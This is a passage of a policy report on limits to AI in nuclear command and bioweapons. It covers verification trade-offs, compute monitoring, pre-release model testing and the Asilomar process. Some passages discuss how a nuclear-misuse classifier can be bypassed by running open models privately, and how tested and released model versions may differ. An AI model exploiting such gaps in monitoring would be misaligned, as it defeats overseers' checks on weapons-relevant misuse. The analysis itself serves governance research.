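Governments could set a threshold for the last part. Suppose a government wants to be 95 per cent confident that its crews miss fewer than one planted error in 20. The crews would have to catch the planted error in 59 exercises in a row, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If they missed any, the government would need more exercises or better software. Crews behave differently when they suspect a drill, so 59 exercises would only be a minimum.

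A standard like this has a drawback, because an adversary who knew that a state required two channels could try to blind one of them. The problem would be most serious for states that plan to launch before enemy warheads land, because they have only minutes to decide. States whose submarines could retaliate after an attack could wait. This is one reason why longer decision times, which the Rome Declaration also calls for, may do more good than any rule about software.

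Governments could adopt most of this for their own safety, without waiting for a treaty. They could disclose the general rules while keeping the equipment secret, and resolution 80/23 calls for voluntary reports of this kind. It is less clear whether anyone else could verify such reports.

### AI and the spread of nuclear weapons

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, formally model a race between technologies that help a state build nuclear weapons and technologies that help others detect the effort. Their "Relative Advantage Index" measures which set of technologies is ahead.

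In the model, AI improves the technologies for building weapons along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off. Detection improves in steps, presumably because agencies have to wait for money, equipment and permission. Between steps, the builder's technology can improve faster than detection, and outsiders become less sure whether they would notice a secret programme. Allison and Herzog simulate different rates of progress and levels of spending on detection, and conclude that detection may no longer be enough unless governments also control some of the technologies that help proliferators.

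These are simulations, so they do not measure how much AI helps anyone today. If inspectors adopted AI as quickly as proliferators did, the gap could close. But the results do give reason to focus on states, especially technically advanced ones. A country that has a nuclear industry and good engineers but lacks a few skills has much more to gain from expert advice than a terrorist group. It might also manage with a smaller programme, which would be harder to spot.

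The main barrier to a first bomb has always been obtaining fissile material rather than knowing how to design the weapon. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. After about three years they had a design that the laboratory judged credible. They did not have to produce any fissile material, the step on which real programmes spend most of their money and run the greatest risk of discovery. AI can help with the engineering but does not remove the need for this material, so the IAEA's material thresholds apply whether or not a proliferator uses AI.

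States that already have nuclear weapons face no comparable barrier, and the NPT does not forbid the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to improve their warheads. If AI helps states design new types, the most practical limit may be a ban on nuclear tests, even though it doesn't mention AI. Few governments would rely on a radically new warhead that nobody had tested, whether people or AI designed it. By October 2025, 178 states had ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it is not in force, and the United States told the committee that it was not pursuing ratification. Better simulation could also make a test ban less effective at restraining new designs, mostly for countries with a lot of old test data.

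### Recognising dangerous nuclear questions

AI companies have trouble judging nuclear misuse by themselves because they may not know which answers are dangerous, and governments, which do know, cannot tell them. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American warhead stockpile, have tried to get around this together. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025), Anthropic described a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear matters into harmless and concerning ones. It was right 96 per cent of the time in preliminary tests. The company had begun using it on Claude's traffic and planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

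The cooperation is promising because the government could tell the company which kinds of question to worry about without sharing weapon designs. But an accuracy figure is of little use without separate error rates for missed threats and false alarms. Suppose one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is concerning. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every concerning conversation. Many of the people flagged would be students, reactor engineers or hospital physicists.

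A company's filter also works only on its own service. A government with a secret weapons programme would be foolish to discuss it with an American chatbot when it could download an open model and run it privately. Such a filter is therefore more likely to stop careless individuals than the advanced states that Allison and Herzog's model highlights.

### A threshold nobody can publish

A capability threshold needs a test, and the best test questions about nuclear weapons are secret. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person produces it. A company that wrote a very good test, or published its model's answers, might be breaking the law.

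An international body could not simply take over the test. The NPT forbids the recognised nuclear-weapon states from helping others make nuclear weapons, and sharing a set of questions that identified the hardest problems, with correct answers, could provide such help. Unclassified questions would be safe to share, but a model might do well on them by repeating textbooks. A threshold based on such scores would flag models for knowledge that has been public for decades.

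A workable threshold would probably have to be an event rather than a score. Each nuclear-armed government could require companies in its territory to submit frontier models before release for private testing by cleared officials. The duty to add safeguards would begin when the officials found that a model gave significant help beyond what a competent engineer could get from public sources at a fixed date, such as 2021. The company would learn the result and the type of problem, while other governments would learn only that the test took place and whether the model passed.

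This arrangement requires a lot of trust, because officials might be lenient with a national champion or use a secret test to hold back a company they disliked. The United States and Britain could compare results, since they already share nuclear weapons information, but neither could do so with China. Testing matters most for open models, because nobody can undo their release. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the arrangement would depend heavily on whether the Chinese government was willing to run such tests itself.

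## Checking compliance

If the United States and China each tested their companies' models in private, each would have to trust the other's reported results. Most Cold War arms control agreements avoided this problem by limiting weapons that each side could observe from outside, such as by satellite. Where outside observation is impossible, one side has to admit the other's inspectors. But governments often refuse because inspectors also learn things they didn't come to check.

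### Why governments refuse inspectors

States seldom agree to limit arms, even though an agreement would save both sides money and each could prove its compliance by letting the other inspect. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a transparency–security trade-off. An inspection that shows a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack it. If one side needs more openness than the other can safely give, no agreement is possible.

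In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. In each period the secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. A state that keeps trying therefore succeeds before anyone catches it with probability

λ / [λ + τ(1 − λ)]

If λ is 10 per cent and τ is 50 per cent, the cheat wins about 18 per cent of the time. If the weapon is quicker to acquire and λ is 50 per cent, the cheat wins 67 per cent of the time. Raising τ to 100 per cent only lowers that to 50 per cent, so the watching state would have to look more often to lower it further. This matters for AI because engineers can put new software into service quickly.

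In the model, an agreement that suited both sides would always be possible, even with imperfect monitoring, if inspections revealed only whether a side was complying. The difficulty arises because inspectors also learn other things.

In the most striking case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

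Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They never limited armies or air forces, because checking those limits would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets can sometimes be eased. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile facilities, then realised that it could not accept them itself. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones.

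Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure does not measure how much of the spending better inspection arrangements could have prevented.

### Telling uses apart, and what else inspectors see

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies make the trade-off worse. One of their two variables is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but the same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb.

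Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use a technology. Nuclear technology has few uses and is usually kept separate from other activities, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about a country's army. Drones have many uses, so an inspector looking for armed drones in a factory could learn about many military and commercial products.

Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 technologies, counting some more than once because they changed over time, for a total of 29 episodes. Five fell into what they call the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspection exposes too much: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. States reached an arms control agreement on only one of these, biotechnology, through the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which lacks verification.

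Space technology shows how a subject can enter the dead zone. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell scientific ones from weapons, so the 1967 Outer Space Treaty did without inspections. By the late 1970s, when the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but could not find an acceptable way to prove the shuttle was harmless, and three rounds of talks failed.

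Nuclear technology is just as hard to judge from outside, but it is much less integrated. This helps explain why states accepted IAEA inspectors.

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI will face insurmountable problems. But AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied, because they left out those that only improve other weapons. They also assigned the scores themselves, and only two of the 29 episodes fell into the most favourable category. Their conclusion is a reasonable warning about military AI in general, but particular limits may be more successful than it suggests.

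### Four limits compared

Vaynman and Volpe did not score the limits below, but their variables can be applied to each of them:

| Limit | Can outsiders tell permitted from banned use? | What else would inspection expose? | What outsiders could observe | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Hardly: a command post looks the same with or without the software | War plans, communications and weak points | Published policy, staffing, some exercises | The software, and how far leaders rely on it in a crisis |
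| Testing before a frontier model's release | Fairly well: the release is public, and a missing test report is noticeable | Trade secrets, and some military ones if armed forces use the model | The release date, the report, how the released model behaves | Models kept for internal or government use; whether the tested version is the one on sale |
| Restricted biological training data | Hardly: the same data serve medicine | Drug research across a whole industry | Who uses controlled databases; what a released model can do | Private copies, data a state produces itself, later retraining |
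| No AI in new warhead designs | Hardly at all: the same laboratories look after old warheads | The weapon designs themselves | Nuclear test explosions, new missiles, large computer purchases | Almost all design work, including whether AI played any part |

Testing before release is the easiest limit to check because release is public. The two nuclear limits are hard to check, even though nuclear weapons are a niche technology, because the relevant software is among a state's most closely guarded secrets. Coe and Vaynman similarly point out that plants producing fissile material are large and few, while turning the material into a weapon is quick, small-scale work that could be done at many military bases.

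Human control may also become harder to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that the United States plans to link all its armed forces, including nuclear command, in a single command network. An inspector examining the nuclear part might then learn a good deal about conventional forces.

Nuclear verification depends on physical measurement. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors used neutron detectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. No existing instrument can show, to every expert's satisfaction, what harm an AI system might do.

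### Computing sites

Large computing sites are the part of AI that most resembles a nuclear plant. They need power, cooling and thousands of specialised chips. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that intelligence agencies probably already know where the biggest sites are.

Monitoring data centres could support a rule on frontier models but would miss many biological design tools, because they take far less computing power to train. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would keep about 32,000 chips busy for 90 days, which is difficult to hide. The largest version of the biological tool Evo 2 would need about 700 chips for the same period, and Evo 1 only about four.

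Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, to provide evidence that could later be checked by other methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) catalogues ways to track chips, inspect sites and enforce export controls, but leaves out consumer graphics chips and assesses only technical feasibility.

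*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports two weaknesses in the comparison supporters often make between chips and uranium. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect, and the nuclear field has no equivalent to publishing a trained model's weights. Once the weights are published, others can run the model without repeating the training run that inspectors were watching for.

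States have tried controlling chip exports, but methods for inspecting how a rival uses its chips are still mostly being researched. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check whether certain AI research has stopped, from search warrants to reviews of training code, and concedes that some are not ready to use.

### Tests, incidents and insiders

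Companies already report test results and let outside evaluators test their models, mostly on their own terms. SecureBio tests OpenAI's models for biological risks, and Britain's AI Security Institute was the only non-American government organisation to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, according to tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. Outside testing can find faults, as SecureBio's did in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Companies correct such faults by supplying new versions, so evaluators also have to confirm which version goes on sale.

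An agreement would need to give evaluators a right of access that a company could not withdraw after a bad result. The United Nations' scientific advisers warn in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that developers' own reports cannot replace outside checks.

Incident reporting is a less expensive way to check compliance, but it reveals less because a company or government describes only what went wrong. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to pass national rules on incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

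States have barely begun to check each other's compliance with limits on AI. At talks with Chinese officials in Manhattan in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. By November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) was advertising a discussion of how the two countries were moving forward with an emergency channel. Such a channel could reduce panic after an accident, but a government that was breaking an agreement would not use it to report its own violations.

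Whistleblowers can reveal activity that satellites and sensors would miss. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. That disclosure depended on chance, so a planned inspection regime cannot rely on similar ones. SB 53 protects some employees of AI companies who report dangers, but it does not protect an officer in a nuclear command centre, who might go to prison, or an engineer in China. Whistleblowing therefore reveals more about open societies than closed ones.

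### How much checking is enough?

Better technology will not settle how much checking is enough. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a scientist; each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

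Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. Records of chip use would help show compliance, but they could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computers and where its bottlenecks are. A government that feared such leaks would hand over less data. Opponents of the agreement in the other country would then call it unverifiable and demand more access, which would increase the fear of leaks.

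His remedy is to design each check so that the inspected side can see exactly what information leaves the site, and to test how much a rival could infer from it. He admits that nobody has shown this to work against a determined state. He also wants the two sides to test equipment together before they negotiate. Seismologists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades.

Chinese and Western researchers have started to work on this together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) examines how to turn broad goals into claims that each side can check. The researchers say that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

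### AI as a tool for inspectors

AI could ease the trade-off by letting states learn more without entering each other's sites. Reconnaissance satellites did this in the 1970s and helped make limits on long-range missiles possible. Software that compares satellite images and combines them with other data could do the same now.

Combining data works because several weak signs together can provide stronger evidence. Suppose one laboratory in 1,000 is doing banned work, and three independent signs are each five times as common at such laboratories as at innocent ones. A laboratory with all three signs then has about an 11 per cent chance, or one in nine, of doing banned work, up from 0.1 per cent. A list of laboratories with all three signs would be extremely useful to an agency that could inspect them, but if nobody could, about eight in nine accusations based on the list would be wrong.

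The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose working group on AI reported in March 2026, has inspectors who could follow up such leads. Its members must declare their chemical weapons production facilities and open them to inspection, and they have declared 97. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so AI would have much less existing verification work to support.

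In September 2025, President Trump nevertheless told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the specialist blog The Trench, says this seemed to signal a change after more than two decades of American opposition to verification. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

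Specialists had doubts about the technology. A fermenter can make vaccines or weapons, and Fluegel found no expert who thought AI alone could close the gap. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, are more hopeful, suggesting that AI could scan purchases of laboratory equipment, look for signs of engineering in genetic samples and help distinguish natural outbreaks from deliberate ones. They also warn that using these methods shows adversaries how investigators detect violations.

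By October the American proposal had become broader and vaguer. In a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States (2025) invited others to help develop "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools". In early December Fluegel complained of a lack of further action and feared that Washington would lose interest. Later that month Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary responsible for arms control, gave the keynote speech at an event beside the BWC talks in Geneva. The event's programme, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion, which suggests that the system was at an early stage.

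The BWC working group has not settled verification either, and its August 2026 session adopted only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Perhaps the most useful suggestion is Fluegel's more modest one, that the United States could offer poorer countries AI tools to help them prepare the voluntary reports the convention already invites.

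### Promises that nobody can check

Governments will be unable to check compliance with some limits for years, and have to decide whether to agree to them anyway. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that such agreements bind only honest governments. It says that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process, and keeps observing "the substance and 'spirit' of an agreement" long after its opponents have stopped. The Soviet biological weapons programme is an obvious precedent for cheating, and Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat in the same way.

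According to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

A promise can be worth making even if nobody can check it. It gives officers and engineers grounds to refuse an order that would break it, and makes clear to potential whistleblowers what counts as a violation. It can also shape training and budgets before a banned use becomes normal. Most parties to the Biological Weapons Convention seem to have complied without inspectors, although many probably never wanted biological weapons.

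As with Dodge and Hochberg's objection, much depends on what an honest government loses if its rival cheats. A government gives up so little by keeping humans in control of nuclear launches that the promise is worth making even if nobody ever inspects a Chinese or Russian command post. Restricting the most dangerous biological data could slow some medical research, but it would still make those data harder for terrorists to get.

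The case for banning the use of AI to design warheads is weaker. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if outsiders had only a 2 per cent chance of noticing the work in each period, and the work had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, a cheat would succeed before being noticed about 85 per cent of the time. The other side might not be in immediate danger, since its existing warheads would still deter an attack, but it would have little reason to trust the ban. A ban on nuclear test explosions would cover less of the design work, but seismometers can help check compliance.

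## Who would set the limits

For early limits to work, the governments and companies that matter must also accept them, which depends a good deal on who writes them. Shaw and colleagues think nobody is currently well placed to do so, because AI developers, governments and weapons experts each see only part of the problem and have no standing forum for sharing what they know. Shaw and colleagues have therefore helped to start one, the Asilomar process, named after the Californian conference grounds where it first met.

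### The Asilomar process so far

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) held the first conference on 8 and 9 April 2026, with support from a private donor. CNS (2026) reports that more than 100 people came from AI companies, American national laboratories, several foreign ministries, universities and research institutes. CNS's programme, *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), lists speakers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, two American weapons laboratories and the Swiss foreign ministry. It lists nobody from Anthropic or from any Chinese or Russian institution, though such people may have been in the audience. Stanford specialists led the discussions of China and of Europe and Russia.

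Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) set out seven principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, published on 18 June. As the conference's secretariat, they adopted the principles themselves after hearing the participants, so nobody can cite them as the view of OpenAI or of Switzerland. The organisers of a 2017 AI conference at the same site were stricter, keeping only the principles that at least 90 per cent of attendees supported, and still had 23.

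Shaw and colleagues report that several states and leading AI companies, which they don't name, have endorsed the need for an ongoing process. Agreeing to another meeting, however, is much easier than agreeing to a limit. The second conference is due in April 2027, with UNIDIR and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab as partners.

### Which principles could anyone test?

Most of the seven principles state aims, but a few contain something an outsider could check:

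| Principle | What an outsider could check | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Protect human survival | Nothing specific | What counts as eroding a barrier against the use of these weapons? |
| 2. Keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under meaningful human control | Whether software can start or authorise a launch; whether auditors can examine the data and logic of decision-support software | How would a government show that a new system lowers the risk of nuclear use? |
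| 3. Strengthen nonproliferation and strategic stability | Nothing specific | Which commitments should states make? |
| 4. Developers help to anticipate risks | Whether a company assessed a model before releasing it | Which tests, what pass mark, and what happens after a bad result? |
| 5. Use AI responsibly in monitoring and verification | Whether inspectors' software meets their existing standards of evidence | Whose standards apply in biology, which has no inspectors? |
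| 6. Include the whole world | Whether limits on access come with efforts to reduce the demand for weapons | Who takes part, and how do they decide? |
| 7. Prevent disinformation and attacks on facilities | Nothing specific | Which safeguards, and who builds them? |

Only the second principle contains a threshold, because it forbids AI to "initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause" the use of nuclear weapons. "Initiate" and "authorize" are clear enough for a treaty, but "cause" is not. If a president launches because software misread a radar signal, the software has arguably caused the launch, so the ban could cover nearly everything that feeds into a decision.

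The same principle would allow new surveillance and command systems only when they have been shown to reduce the risk of nuclear use, which puts the burden of proof on the government that wants the system. Read literally, the principle applies even to a new radar satellite with no AI in it. Nobody can measure that risk well enough to pass such a test, though governments could measure substitutes such as the number of false alarms or the minutes a leader has to decide.

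The fourth principle is that developers should assess new capabilities before release, which the leading companies already do. It would add more to current practice if it specified a test or a consequence.

Berke and colleagues describe the principles as an agenda for further work, open to refinement, so it would be unfair to expect finished thresholds after one meeting. But Shaw and colleagues write that the time to develop shared standards and thresholds "has already arrived". At their late-2026 pace, Anthropic and OpenAI will each release about four rounds of new models between the first and second conferences.

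### The 1975 conference and its funders

The organisers chose Asilomar because about 150 people met there in February 1975 to decide how biologists could resume experiments they had put off. Scientists had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and they did.

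The conference participants agreed on a level of containment for each kind of experiment. Riskier work needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments had to wait. The conference produced these rough thresholds and standards within a few days, which the 2026 meeting did not do.

The scientists' statement had no legal force until 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the country's biology research, turned its ideas into guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants. A university that ignored them could lose its funding. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in the late 1970s as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. The guidelines are among the best historical examples of a limit that was set early and could be corrected.

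The guidelines did not bind private companies, though several followed them voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 to extend the rules, but none passed. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, adopted its own ordinance that year covering every laboratory in the city, and many biotechnology companies still moved there.

AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so no research funder can discipline them in this way. The US government's nearest equivalent is its power as a customer, which did not make Anthropic give way in its dispute with the Pentagon.

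Funders still have power over university groups that build biological design tools, most of which fall below compute thresholds. A research agency could require grant-holders not to train models on the most sensitive virus data, and could loosen the rule later. The 1975 Asilomar precedent is therefore a fairly good model for academic biology but a poor one for frontier AI companies.

It also dealt with an easier problem. The scientists wanted to prevent accidents in their own laboratories, and nobody wanted those accidents to happen. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly building up a biological weapons programme that would use the same techniques.

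### What Pugwash did

Shaw and colleagues' other model is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in 1957 when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Canada. Participants spoke privately and for themselves, then went home and talked to their governments. The organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with one of its founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat.

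Historians give Pugwash some credit for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and early technical work towards the bans on biological and chemical weapons. The missile defence treaty is probably the best-known case. In the mid-1960s Soviet leaders saw nothing wrong with defending their cities against missiles. American scientists spent several years making the case against such defences to Soviet colleagues, and the Soviet government eventually changed its position. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that these contacts helped to change Soviet policy, but it is difficult to say how much, because Soviet leaders also worried about the cost of a race in defences and about American plans to build them.

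Pugwash gave governments ideas and people who understood them, and the governments negotiated the limits themselves. That makes it a sensible model for AI in nuclear command, where governments own the systems and can restrain themselves at any time. But Pugwash worked because it included Soviet scientists whom their own leaders trusted. An Asilomar process can't play the same role without Chinese and Russian participants whom their leaders trust, however good its discussions are. UNIDIR deals with all of these governments, so its role in the 2027 meeting may help.

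### Companies, states and international bodies

Companies can act on a new danger before anyone else, but they have been free to drop their commitments. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not show adequate safeguards before a model crossed a capability threshold. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, reports that the February 2026 version replaced that commitment with public goals that Anthropic calls non-binding. The new version was stricter in other ways, adding regular risk reports and outside review in high-risk cases. No outsider could have enforced the old commitment, which Sofi calls binding, and Anthropic needed nobody's consent to drop it.

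Anthropic's reason was that its competitors had made no equivalent promise. The Centre for the Governance of AI, quoted by Sofi, thought this reasoning meant Anthropic should push for stronger regulation, and that its efforts to do so were lagging. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress, and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder. It was a leaked discussion draft, but it suggests why Herzog and colleagues want outsiders involved when companies define their own limits.

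States can make rules that companies must obey, and they command the armed forces. But they disagree widely with one another and are often divided internally. In the United States, for example, President Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety while members of both parties are drafting it.

International bodies have the broadest support but the least power over companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states and the legal power to inspect, but Sofi points out that it cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its test results. He wants developers to have their tests for weapons-related dangers judged by an outside body with the relevant expertise.

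The OPCW has no direct power over chemical manufacturers either. Its members promised to pass national laws that oblige their companies to declare certain chemicals and admit inspectors. The American chemical industry supported the treaty and helped to design inspections that protected trade secrets. International bodies lack even this indirect power over AI companies, mainly because no treaty yet requires governments to pass such laws for them. If one did, the companies would have good reason to help write the inspection rules, as the chemical industry did.

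### Routes to an obligation in December 2026

So far the United States has a voluntary accord. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed at the White House to stronger internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* considers the safeguards sensible but doubts that a pledge phrased in words like "should" will slow anyone down.

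The accord now has deadlines, with the companies promising to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If each company writes its own minimum standards, the auditors may end up checking compliance with six different sets of rules.

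In September the advocacy group ARI (2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards. Three bills now in Congress go some way towards this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

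- The FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check models.
- The MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations, but a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet standards set by the government.

A biological threshold would fit best in the SAFE AI Act's standards or the MONITOR Act's licences. Under the FRONTIER Act, the public might learn more about a model's dangers without the law defining how much danger is too much. All three acts target AI developers, so they would do little about how the Pentagon uses software in nuclear command.

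None is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with a single Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. Duball reports that the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, already considers the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI "rendered obsolete" by technical progress, which is an example of the pacing problem.

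Washington and Beijing opened another route to agreed limits in September, when they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications. The two governments promised only to "exchange views on risks and benefits", a phrase that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called it artificial intelligence. Negotiators could hold a dialogue despite this difference, but they would have to resolve it before writing a limit.

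Britain's plan is the most ambitious but the least detailed. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails, none of which mentions nuclear or biological weapons: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of "bad actors". Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

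The G20 includes six of the nine nuclear-armed states, among them the United States and China. Its leaders have already addressed nuclear weapons, declaring in Bali in 2022 that their use or threatened use was inadmissible. G20 declarations are not legally binding, and each needs every member's agreement. But a compact could commit governments to pass similar laws at home, which might be enough for rules on releasing AI models.

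### Antitrust law

If governments take too long, companies could agree on limits among themselves, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rival companies to hold back a product may look like such an agreement. Good intentions are unlikely to protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges.

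The Asilomar process needs companies to share both technical standards and thresholds. Courts usually tolerate shared technical standards, so companies could probably agree on how to test a model for biological dangers. A joint promise not to sell any model that scores above a certain level would carry much more antitrust risk.

The lawyers may also have worried when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the White House meeting that developers were "moving together as one". A president's approval does not by itself exempt an agreement from antitrust law. Congress could create an exemption, and there are precedents. In 2020, for example, the government used the Defense Production Act to protect medical suppliers that coordinated deliveries during the COVID-19 pandemic. A threshold set by law would remove most of the difficulty, because each company would be obeying the law instead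 of an agreement with its rivals.

### How many countries should take part?

Shaw and colleagues want people from around the world to take part in the process because they think those who bear the consequences of new rules should help shape them. They also want to avoid repeating the inequalities that have long weakened nuclear and biological governance. But Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, expects agreement to get harder as more countries join.

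Arithmetic supports Lewis. If each government has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a text, whatever the others do, two governments will both accept it 81 per cent of the time, all nine nuclear-armed states 39 per cent of the time, and all 191 NPT parties almost never. Real governments follow their allies and dislike standing alone, so large conferences reach agreement more often than this, but each extra veto still makes agreement less likely.

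For nuclear command, a small group seems right to begin with. Only nine governments have anything to give up, and the rest of the world would benefit from their restraint without doing anything. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) announces a project to find measures that Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept, and suggests that cooperation may be easier where AI and nuclear weapons meet than elsewhere in either field. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi gives this some support, since the two governments agreed in one sentence on something the NPT parties could not agree on.

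Biology is less suited to a deal between two powers, though they could start one. In *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on the day of the leaders' September meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged them to begin work on AI and bioweapons immediately. Such a deal could cover most frontier models. But DNA suppliers, laboratories and university groups are spread across many countries, and a limit on data or tools needs their cooperation. Their governments will want something in return, such as vaccines, training or access to the restricted tools.

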